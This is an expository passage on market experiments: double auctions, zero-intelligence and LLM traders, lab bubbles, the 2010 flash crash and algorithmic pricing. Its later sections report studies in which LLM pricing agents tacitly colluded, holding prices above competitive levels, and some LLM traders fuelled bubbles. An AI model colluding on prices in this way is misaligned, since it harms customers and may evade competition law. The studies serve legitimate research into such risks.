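*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes double-auction markets of twelve traders, either business students or programs. Each program, on its turn, picked a whole number between 1 and 200 at random as its price. Some programs could pick any number in that range, even one that meant a loss, while others could pick only prices that avoided a loss. Across five patterns of supply and demand, the programs that could not make a loss achieved efficiency close to 99%, much like the students. Those that could make a loss achieved about 90%.

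The market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers helps to explain this. Suppose each buyer's bid is equally likely to be any amount between zero and the buyer's value. The buyer with a value of $3.25 then bids above $1.50 on 54% of turns, and the buyer with a value of $1.75 on only 14%. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, and by the same logic so do the sellers with the lowest costs. A trader whose offer is too poor to be accepted loses nothing and soon makes another.

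Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), they applied the same idea to price ceilings set above the equilibrium price and floors set below it. Such limits affect laboratory markets, although in theory they should change nothing. By Ladley's count, the random traders reproduced five of the seven effects seen in experiments, which suggests that those five do not depend on clever strategy.

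Random traders do less well on prices. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images. In Smith's market with identical sellers, for example, no seller can trade below $3.10 without a loss, so prices can only vary upwards and the average ends up above equilibrium. In the symmetric market, prices that are too high and too low tend to cancel out. Cliff and Bruten then gave their traders a very simple form of machine learning, and the results came much closer to those of human traders.

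Gjerstad and Shachat object that individual prices in Gode and Sunder's simulations never settle. In a typical round, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders and 1.74 for programs that used past offers to estimate which prices the other side would accept.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the conclusion about rules, because Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as something the market imposes. An exchange has no information about what a good is worth to a buyer, so it cannot stop the buyer from paying too much. The buyer has to refuse bad deals, which is a modest form of rationality. This objection seems right, and it means that the auction can make up for traders' lack of strategy only if they refuse to trade at a loss.

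*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that traders can keep drawing fresh random offers. Without it, avoiding losses is no longer enough to secure an efficient result, and learning helps a great deal. The double auction still does better than the other sequential trading rules in the comparison. Sunder's later essay, *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), takes a more qualified view than the 1993 paper, that only some market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are.

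In a recent theorem, good outcomes also come from the auction's rules, but under different assumptions. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, studied repeated auctions in which an exchange collects all the offers and then clears them together. Traders bid truthfully, offering the price at which a trade would leave them no better or worse off, given what they already own. No one is worse off after an auction, and the remaining gains from trade never grow. Pennanen proved that any prices and holdings the process keeps returning to form a competitive equilibrium, though one that depends on how trading has redistributed wealth. The result covers markets with many goods, where the imaginary auctioneer's price adjustments can fail.

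Pennanen's model does not fully explain Smith's results, because its traders keep what they buy, while Smith's students started each round afresh and had to learn from the previous one. Real traders also do not bid truthfully if they can gain by holding out for a better price. Pennanen cites studies suggesting that strategic bidding slows convergence without preventing it.

### LLM agents in Smith's market

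Jia and Yuan (2024) reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* that LLM traders, unlike people, failed to reach equilibrium. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, using newer models and running each set-up ten times. They also changed the rules so that the market accepted an offer only if it improved on the standing bid or ask. Jia and Yuan's market had recorded whatever prices the agents posted and matched any that crossed.

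Struski and colleagues filled the market of 11 buyers and 11 sellers with copies of a single model, either Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Each run had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded, and the agent could make an offer or pass. Each agent was told to maximise profit and saw its own value or cost, the standing bid and ask, and the history of offers.

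| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Price dispersion, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Price dispersion, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Price dispersion, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
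| Price dispersion, Smith's students | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

No group of agents fully reached equilibrium, and the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best. Its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and its final price dispersion was about the same as the students' initial dispersion. It averaged 6.2 trades in the last round, slightly more than the equilibrium number, so most of the surplus lost by then was probably due to trades by agents who would not have traded at equilibrium.

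GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem, averaging only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round because its agents kept improving the standing offer by one cent. Each step makes sense for the agent, since it puts the agent first in line and gives up almost no profit, but a rival can do the same on the next turn. If the bid opens at $1.50 and the ask at $2.50, closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 100 offers, a third of the round.

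In all three groups, agents improved the best bid or ask by one cent far more often than by any other amount, but the models differed in when they accepted a price. Gemini agents did so when the spread was about $0.50 on average, while GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until it was close to zero. Waiting for a better price can mean missing a profitable trade. For example, a buyer who values the good at $3.25 and sees a bid of $2.00 and an ask of $2.10 could accept the ask and make $1.15 at once. Bidding $2.01 instead might eventually save a few cents, but it risks the whole $1.15.

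Struski and colleagues attribute the difference between working and stalled markets to this willingness to cross the spread. It is only part of the explanation, because Gemini crossed the widest spreads and was still less efficient than GPT-5.4 mini in every round but the first. Agents that accept a price while the spread is wide also trade at widely varying prices (Gemini's price dispersion never fell below 20), which allows trades by buyers and sellers who would not trade at the equilibrium price.

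Buyers and sellers also behaved differently, although the market is symmetric and gives neither side an advantage. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were more than $0.25. The buyers' larger concessions probably kept the average price above $2.00, but they also helped trades to happen. Opening offers also influenced the other side. After one side of a GPT-5.4 market made the first offer, the first agent to reply from the other side opened at its own value or cost in all but one case, giving up any profit before bargaining began.

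Gemini was the only model whose written reasoning Struski and colleagues could read. When its agents crossed the spread, their reasoning used words such as "secure" and "waiting" more often, and words such as "maximize" and "increment" less often. This fits a shift from protecting profit to securing a trade. Struski and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decision.

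It is unclear why a smaller model would do better. The experiment compared only one large and one small model from the same company, and it was not a test of model size.

### What traders should be told

Smith's students and the LLM agents in his market knew only their own value or cost and what others had offered. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when LLM traders know more. They tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a one-shot auction with three buyers and three sellers.

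Each trader submits a single price without seeing the others' prices, so traders cannot improve their offers in small steps. The auction ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and pairs them in that order. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until the first pair whose bid is below its ask, where trading stops.

In one version, traders knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The exact figures lowered efficiency for nine of the ten models, among them these five:

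| | Efficiency with rankings only | Efficiency with exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still paired the right traders, and for every model those pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers who could see how much buyers would pay asked for more, and in nearly every model buyers offered less. Suppose a buyer values the good at $3.25 and a seller's cost is $0.75. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask $2.75 and the buyer offer $1.25, so they don't trade and the $2.50 surplus is lost. The losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a substantial gain. Showing traders exact figures also lowered overall efficiency by 5 to 15 percentage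 points in all six pairings of different models.

More information is harmful here because the auction already determines who should trade, so traders can use the extra detail only to demand a better price. Detail can be more useful when agents have to find good trades themselves. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents barter several goods. With two goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten goods, which allow far more possible exchanges, nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

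They also had pairs bargain over the price of one good. With four messages allowed, exact figures raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the agreements divided the gains much less evenly.

Hayek admired markets because people need to know very little to take part in them. In these auctions, most of the models did better when they had less information. This result may not carry over to repeated trading, because a trader who asked too high a price in the one-shot auction had no chance to learn from the mistake.

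### Slow convergence or none

Struski and colleagues leave open whether their markets would eventually reach equilibrium. The answer depends partly on whether this means convergence within a round, which requires offers to meet before time runs out, or across rounds, which requires traders to learn from earlier prices.

More turns would almost certainly help with the first. Three hundred turns among 22 agents is about 14 each if nobody trades, and GPT-5.4 agents were often still closing the spread when the round ended. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because Smith called for final offers before closing a round, which warned the students to settle. The LLM agents were told there was a cap on orders but not how large it was, so they had less reason to hurry, at least in the first round. After that, the agents could tell from the history of offers roughly when earlier rounds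 had stopped, yet GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 trades in round 4.

The models differed in how much they improved across rounds. GPT-5.4 mini converged slowly, as its efficiency rose and its price dispersion mostly fell. GPT-5.4's results varied too much to show a clear trend, although its lowest dispersion and highest efficiency both came in the last round. Gemini did not converge. Its efficiency fell for three consecutive rounds before partly recovering, and its prices were most scattered in the fifth round. Longer rounds might let it make more trades, but would not obviously help it find the right price. Five rounds are too few to rule out later improvement, and the human benchmark comes from a single class of students.

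Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97% in the one-shot auction suggests that its trouble lies partly in how it handles the continuous rules. The comparison is loose because the two markets differ in size and in what traders know, but it points to changing the rules as a possible remedy. An exchange could require larger price steps, announce the deadline, or collect offers and clear them together. It would also help to know how random traders do in the same market with the same cap of 300 turns. If they came near the 99% that Gode and Sunder found elsewhere, the problem would clearly be how the LLM agents bargain and not the cap.

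Struski and colleagues point out that slow convergence also does harm, because until a market converges it wastes surplus and its prices are a poor guide for anyone who relies on them.

### Collusion without a competitive baseline

Poor convergence also makes collusion harder to detect. Struski and colleagues cite 2025 work by Agrawal and others that took prices above the competitive level, and sellers cutting their asks by only one cent at a time, as evidence of collusion among LLM agents. But high prices are evidence of collusion only if agents that were not colluding would have reached the competitive price.

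GPT-5.4 mini showed both signs. Its average price was above $2.00 in every round, and its sellers mostly moved by one cent. But the price was highest in the first round, before the agents had any shared history on which to build cooperation, and it fell as they gained experience. GPT-5.4's average price was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds. An investigator who used $2.00 as the benchmark might suspect a sellers' cartel in the first market and a buyers' cartel in the second. A low number of trades is also ambiguous. A sellers' cartel holds back supply to raise the price, but GPT-5.4's agents made only about half the equilibrium number of trades and raised the price little, if at all.

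A better benchmark would be the price that the same models reach under the same rules when they have no opportunity to collude, for instance because every round uses new agents and keeps no record of past offers. Researchers could then restore that opportunity and measure how far prices move. Struski and colleagues' markets do not quite provide this benchmark, because the agents traded for five rounds and could see one another's past offers, so some unspoken cooperation was possible. Evidence that does not depend on the price level, such as messages between sellers or retaliation against a seller that undercuts the others, is easier to interpret.

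## Asset markets: laboratory bubbles and the crash of 6 May 2010

In Smith's classroom markets, buyers could not resell, so a unit was worth whatever the buyer's card said. Buyers can resell shares and houses, so what these are worth to them depends partly on what other people will pay later. When traders can resell, the same double auction that settled quickly in the classroom often produces a bubble, in which the price climbs far above what the asset will ever pay out, and then a crash.

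### A share whose value everyone knows

Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, gave traders cash and shares and let them trade for 15 or 30 periods. At the end of each period, every share paid the same dividend, drawn at random from a distribution that the traders knew. In the version that Porter and Smith describe in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, trading lasted 15 periods and the dividend averaged $0.24. A share's fundamental value, the expected total of its remaining dividends, therefore started at $3.60 and fell by $0.24 each period. The experimenters announced this value before every period to prevent misunderstanding.

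Suppose five dividends remain, so that a share is worth $1.20. A trader who buys one for $2.00 and keeps it will lose $0.80 on average. Paying more than the share is worth is still sensible if someone else will pay even more. For example, a trader who buys at $2.00, collects one dividend and resells at $2.20 makes about $0.44.

Fourteen of the 22 experiments produced a bubble and then a crash. Inexperienced traders typically pushed the price to two or three times fundamental value, and in nearly all cases it fell back by the last period. Since a share pays the same to whoever holds it, trading creates little surplus, and a bubble mostly moves money from late buyers to early sellers. The useful measure of a good outcome is therefore how close the price stays to fundamental value.

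Experience helps a great deal, at least when the same group of traders returns:

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the price swing, as a multiple of $3.60 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Length of the boom, in periods | 9.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Trades per share in existence | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Number of markets | 19 | 4 | 3 |

The swing is the gap between the price's largest and smallest deviations from fundamental value. The third column rests on only three markets.

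Porter and Smith reviewed 72 experiments, many of which tested ways to prevent bubbles. Fixing the dividend in advance, so that the share carried no risk, made no significant difference. Corporate managers and professional dealers did no better than students on their first attempt. Lending traders money to buy shares made bubbles larger among first-time traders. A futures market, in which traders could agree in advance on a price for period 8, made bubbles smaller but did not eliminate them.

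In theory, well-informed traders should profit by selling overpriced shares and so bring the price down. To test this, experimenters had three graduate students read the 1988 paper, and let them sell borrowed shares as well as their own. The students brought the price down when the other traders had already been through one bubble. In a market of beginners, the students had sold all the shares they were allowed to by period 11, and the bubble continued. Porter and Smith concluded that traders were unsure how the others would behave, and that uncertainty about dividends mattered little.

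### Forecasts that feed back into prices

Cars Hommes and colleagues in Amsterdam isolated the role of expectations by removing trade. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which six people forecast the next price in each of 50 periods, and a computer calculated the price from their average forecast. They earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. They could see past prices but not each other's forecasts.

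The computer used one of two equations, each with a little random noise added:

- Negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)
- Positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

The first represents a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more, which drives the price down. The second represents a stock market, where investors who expect a high price buy more, which drives it up. The equilibrium is 60 in both, because a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60.

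Suppose the last two prices were 50 and 52, and ignore the noise. Trend-followers expect the last change to repeat, so they forecast 54. Adaptive forecasters instead choose a number halfway between their last forecast and the last price. If they also start at 54, the three cases run as follows, with each forecast followed by the price it produces:

| Period | Positive feedback, trend-followers | Negative feedback, trend-followers | Negative feedback, adaptive forecasters |
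|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.0, then 54.3 | 54.0, then 65.7 | 54.0, then 65.7 |
| 4 | 56.6, then 56.7 | 79.4, then 41.5 | 59.9, then 60.1 |
| 5 | 59.2, then 59.2 | 17.3, then 100.7 | 60.0, then 60.0 |

Under negative feedback, trend-followers' forecasts are wrong by more than 7 every time and earn nothing, so they have good reason to stop following the trend. Adaptive forecasters are almost right by their second attempt. Under positive feedback, trend-following is profitable. The price passes 60 in period 6, climbs to about 69.4 in period 12 and then falls, yet no forecast is wrong by more than 0.5. Everyone therefore earns close to the maximum reward while the price swings around its equilibrium.

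People behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Under negative feedback, the price usually settled at 60 within about ten periods. Under positive feedback, participants agreed sooner, but on the wrong price. In one market described in Hommes (2013), *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, they agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three periods, and the price then swung slowly around 60. Hommes explains the difference by supposing that people try several simple rules and keep whichever has recently worked best.

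An earlier version of the positive-feedback experiment, from 2008, produced far larger bubbles with the same equation. Participants forecast two periods ahead, because the current price depended on their forecasts of the next one. If trend-followers again start from 50 and 52, they now add the last price change twice instead of once and forecast 56. Prices then run 56.2, 64.4, 79.7 and 108.0, and keep accelerating. In five of the six human markets, the price rose above 300 and stayed there for at least three periods. Prices often approached 1,000, the highest forecast participants could enter, before the bubbles burst.

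In both designs the experimenters wrote the price equation, so the results show how people forecast under a given kind of feedback, but not how strong that feedback is in any real market.

### LLM traders in the same markets

In the earliest tests of these designs with LLM agents, prices generally stayed closer to the share's value than in human markets. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a share that was always worth 14, because its average dividend of 0.7 matched the 5% interest that 14 units of cash would earn, and each share paid out 14 at the end. The study compared markets made up of 20 copies of one model with 19 human markets. The typical gap between price and value (the root mean squared difference) was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. It was about 5 for GPT-3.5, whose prices rose steadily and never crashed, and about 21 for the average human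 market. Of three markets that mixed six models, two stayed near 14 and one formed a modest bubble.

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that results in the feedback experiment depended on the model. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 periods, nearly as fast as people, while GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, prices soon settled slightly above 60 with GPT-4 but went through long booms and slumps with GPT-3.5. One of those booms ended partly by accident, when an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. GPT-4 converged only if it could see its own reasoning from at least the last three periods.

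Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, then put 15 models through the 2008 design, six copies at a time. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash) stayed at or very near 60. Seven others avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Five formed bubbles:

| | Markets with a bubble | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
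| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

These models' bubbles grew faster than human ones, and all but o3's took longer to deflate. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning mode switched on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles because they can project an accelerating trend but do not work out the fundamental value.

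Better models may not prevent bubbles when different models trade together. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. About half of the 50 runs still produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 quiet periods. The models that had held steady at 60 in single-model markets began to follow the trend once others did, which is profitable under positive feedback.

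In a further test, one agent running a different model joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned 536 points a period, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 in the same position. But Gemini-3-Flash also made the market less stable. Bubbles rose and burst faster when it took part, and more slowly when GPT-5 Mini did.

Gemini-3-Flash also sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it, and it could identify the original experiment when asked. The price may therefore have stayed steady at 60 partly because the model had memorised the experiment. But recognising the experiment is not enough to prevent a bubble, since o3 also recognised it and produced a bubble every time.

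LLM agents are thus steadier than people when every trader is a copy of a model that computes the fundamental value and sticks to it, but not reliably so when the models differ. A real market would contain many models as well as people. All these models are older than those in the one-shot auctions of the previous section, so the ranking is dated, but the incentive to follow a trend when others do does not depend on the model.

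### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Programs far simpler than LLMs were already trading with one another on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within an afternoon in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote them at length in *The Flash Crash*, a study of every trade in the market where the fall began.

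That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Fears about European debt had already unsettled investors that day when, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

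Fast trading firms were among the first buyers. They trade constantly but hold very little, and the 16 most active accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Once they reached their limits they had to sell, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume without adding a buyer who meant to keep the contracts. If volume is 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program aims to sell 900. If the fast firms then double the volume by trading those contracts among themselves, the program aims to sell 1,800 in the next minute, although demand has not grown. This is positive feedback again, through volume instead of expectations.

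By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, gave Congress a second-by-second account of what followed. At 2:45:27 the index future stood just under 1,070 points. Several traders sold at once and took it to 1,062. That triggered a stop order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and the sale of its 150 contracts took the price to 1,058.25. This triggered a second stop order, and the price reached 1,056. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

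At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped matching orders for five seconds. A rule called Stop Logic triggers this pause automatically when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened at 1,056.75 with an auction, as it does every morning. Three minutes later the price was 1,097, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

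Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The market-wide trading halts that regulators introduced after the 1987 crash did not take effect, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% and only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt at that time of day.

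### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff said the sequence began with the fund's selling program. The CME had reviewed the same hour within days of the crash and found that no one had traded abnormally, though it had an obvious interest in defending its market. Both findings can be true if each program behaved as its owner intended but the programs together caused the harm.

The fast firms' role in the crash is less clear. Kirilenko and colleagues identified these firms from their trading on the three previous days, then compared changes in their holdings with changes in the price, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as before it, whereas slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, changed their behaviour. But the fast firms usually bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and just before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively.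 That pattern can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce, even if it does little harm on a normal day. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that the fast firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version avoids causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other.

Other researchers point to warning signs in the order flow hours before the crash, and to evidence that the usual link between the E-mini and funds tracking the same index broke down. There was also some manipulation that day. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much those orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

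No one has shown that bad news about companies caused the fall, and the quick recovery makes that unlikely. The price began to recover while the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the size of its order cannot explain the crash on its own. Any explanation must also include the shortage of buyers willing to hold the contracts the fund sold.

### Pauses and price limits

Regulators responded by extending halts to individual shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trial of such halts began in June 2010 and a trial of new rules for cancelling trades began in September. In 2013 a system called limit up–limit down replaced the trial halts. It blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and suspends trading if the price stays at the edge of the permitted range. Regulators also lowered the first threshold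 for a market-wide halt from a 10% fall to 7%. CME Group now has a further safeguard, described in its *Velocity Logic*, that suspends matching for a few seconds and pauses trading in related options.

The five-second pause was a small designed rule inside a process that nobody directed. It gave traders time to place orders and then matched them together, without setting a price or choosing buyers. A moment earlier, each stop order had been filled at whatever bid was left. The timing of the recovery and the longer fall in shares without a pause both suggest that the pause worked. However, this is evidence from only one event, and Duffy mentions buyers returning at 1,056, apparently just before the pause began.

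Rules that slow trading can also do harm. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and Duffy argued that this deepened the declines. In the laboratory, experimenters tried to reduce bubbles by limiting price moves to $0.48 per period, twice the average dividend. With first-time traders, prices swung by 2.51 times the starting value, compared with 1.21 times without the limit, though only two of the markets with the limit used first-time traders. The likely reason, Porter and Smith report, is that traders felt protected from a sudden fall and stayed in longer. When these markets crashed, the price dropped by the full limit each period and nobody traded.

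The limit held the price at a level where no one would buy, whereas the E-mini pause ended in an auction that could settle at any price. Brugler and Linton found that suspensions may not improve trading in the suspended share, but that they help keep disorder from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. They found the reverse in rising markets.

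## Sellers that let algorithms set their prices

In the opening section's example, two firms would earn $20 each if both charged $5, but either could then win every customer by undercutting the other, so both charge $3 and earn $18 each. This reasoning holds if they set prices only once. Most sellers set prices repeatedly and can see what their rivals last charged, so they can make undercutting costly.

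### How a threat can hold prices up

Suppose each firm charges $5 until either one cuts its price, and then charges $3 forever, which economists call a grim trigger strategy. A firm that cuts earns $36 once and $18 in every later period, instead of $20 in every period. Whether cutting is more profitable depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar earned next period. Staying at $5 is worth 20/(1 − δ), and cutting is worth 36 + 18δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.95, the totals are $400 and $378, so the firm stays at $5. With δ = 0.8, they are $100 and $108, so it cuts.

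Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for two sellers who choose between a high price and the one-period Nash price. Let C be each seller's profit when both charge the high price, N the profit when both charge the Nash price, and D the profit from cutting alone. The high price lasts only if both sellers have

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

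Here the threshold is (36 − 20)/(36 − 18), or about 0.89, and the arrangement ends if even one seller is below it. The rival must also notice the cut. If it notices only with probability ρ, the threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)), which is 0.94 when ρ is one half.

The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the sellers would set to maximise their joint profit. Sufficiently patient sellers can use threats to sustain the monopoly price, the Nash price or anything between. Like Arrow and Debreu's theorems, this result shows what can exist, but not which price sellers will reach. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers sustain prices above the Nash price without communicating. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

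Most of the experiments below use the same market. Each unit costs $1 to make, and sellers with lower prices get more of the customers. A seller's share of customers is e^((2 − p)/0.25), where p is its price, divided by 1 plus the sum of that quantity over all sellers. The 1 accounts for people who buy nothing. With two sellers, the Nash price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. The most profitable cut from the monopoly price is to about $1.66. The patience threshold is only about 0.4, because the seller that cuts its price does not win every customer.

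### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find such strategies unaided. Their sellers used Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged last period, and a column for every price it could charge now. An entry estimates the total discounted profit that follows from that choice. In the version that Keppo and colleagues reused, the program updates an entry after each period as follows:

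new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best entry in the next row)

An entry of 6.00 becomes 6.03 if the profit is 0.34 and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. At first the program picks many prices at random, but later it nearly always picks the price with the highest entry.

The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited period, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The result held with differences in cost and demand, changes in the number of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Q-learning sellers in the same market, and profits were 86% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its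 own by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first seller lost money overall.

Other economists doubt that this is collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the dispute. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs that explore too little can end up at high prices simply because they never discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that Asker's programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

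Both explanations can be right, even for the same method. Tran and Yu also put Q-learning programs into a simulated financial market, where traders earn more as a group by trading less. The programs reduced their trading by 86% of the difference between the Nash level and the cartel level, but when one of them traded more, it earned more and the others did not react. Early on, random noise had made some aggressive trades look bad, so the programs had stopped trying them. A near-cartel outcome is therefore not enough to tell whether a threat of retaliation sustains it.

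### German petrol stations

Laboratory pricing programs can practise for millions of periods in a market that never changes, which no real shop can do. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of pricing software at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station, they looked for abrupt, lasting changes (structural breaks) in markers of algorithmic pricing, such as how often the station changed its price. Most breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is already changing. They therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict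 adoption by its stations, since a brand-wide decision should depend little on conditions in one neighbourhood.

Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, did not rise at stations that adopted pricing algorithms but had no local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the algorithms. A 2020 draft by the same researchers found the same pattern in two-station markets and put the rise at 28%.

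Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station with no rival. The pattern suggests that the way two programs react to each other also matters. But margins cannot show whether the programs punished price cuts or matched them so quickly that cutting won no customers. The adoption dates are also estimates, and a station that adopted a program without visibly changing its behaviour would count as a non-adopter.

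### LLM agents as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training, during which a competitor may be able to exploit them. An LLM agent can start setting prices from a written instruction. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first experiment on whether such agents collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

They placed two GPT-4 agents in the market above for 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It did not know the demand formula and could not send messages. They tested two versions of the prompt, instructing the agents in both to seek the highest long-run profit and never mentioning collusion. In the first, they warned against actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged exploration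 and noted that pricing below the competitor can increase sales.

Across 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the Nash price. They were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes even above the monopoly price. Agents given that prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and found that prices rose significantly when they ran the market again.

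Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall than in the main experiment. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29% ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. LLM agents therefore do not always set supracompetitive prices, and one sentence in their instructions can affect prices as much as the market does.

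### Unequal sellers and larger markets

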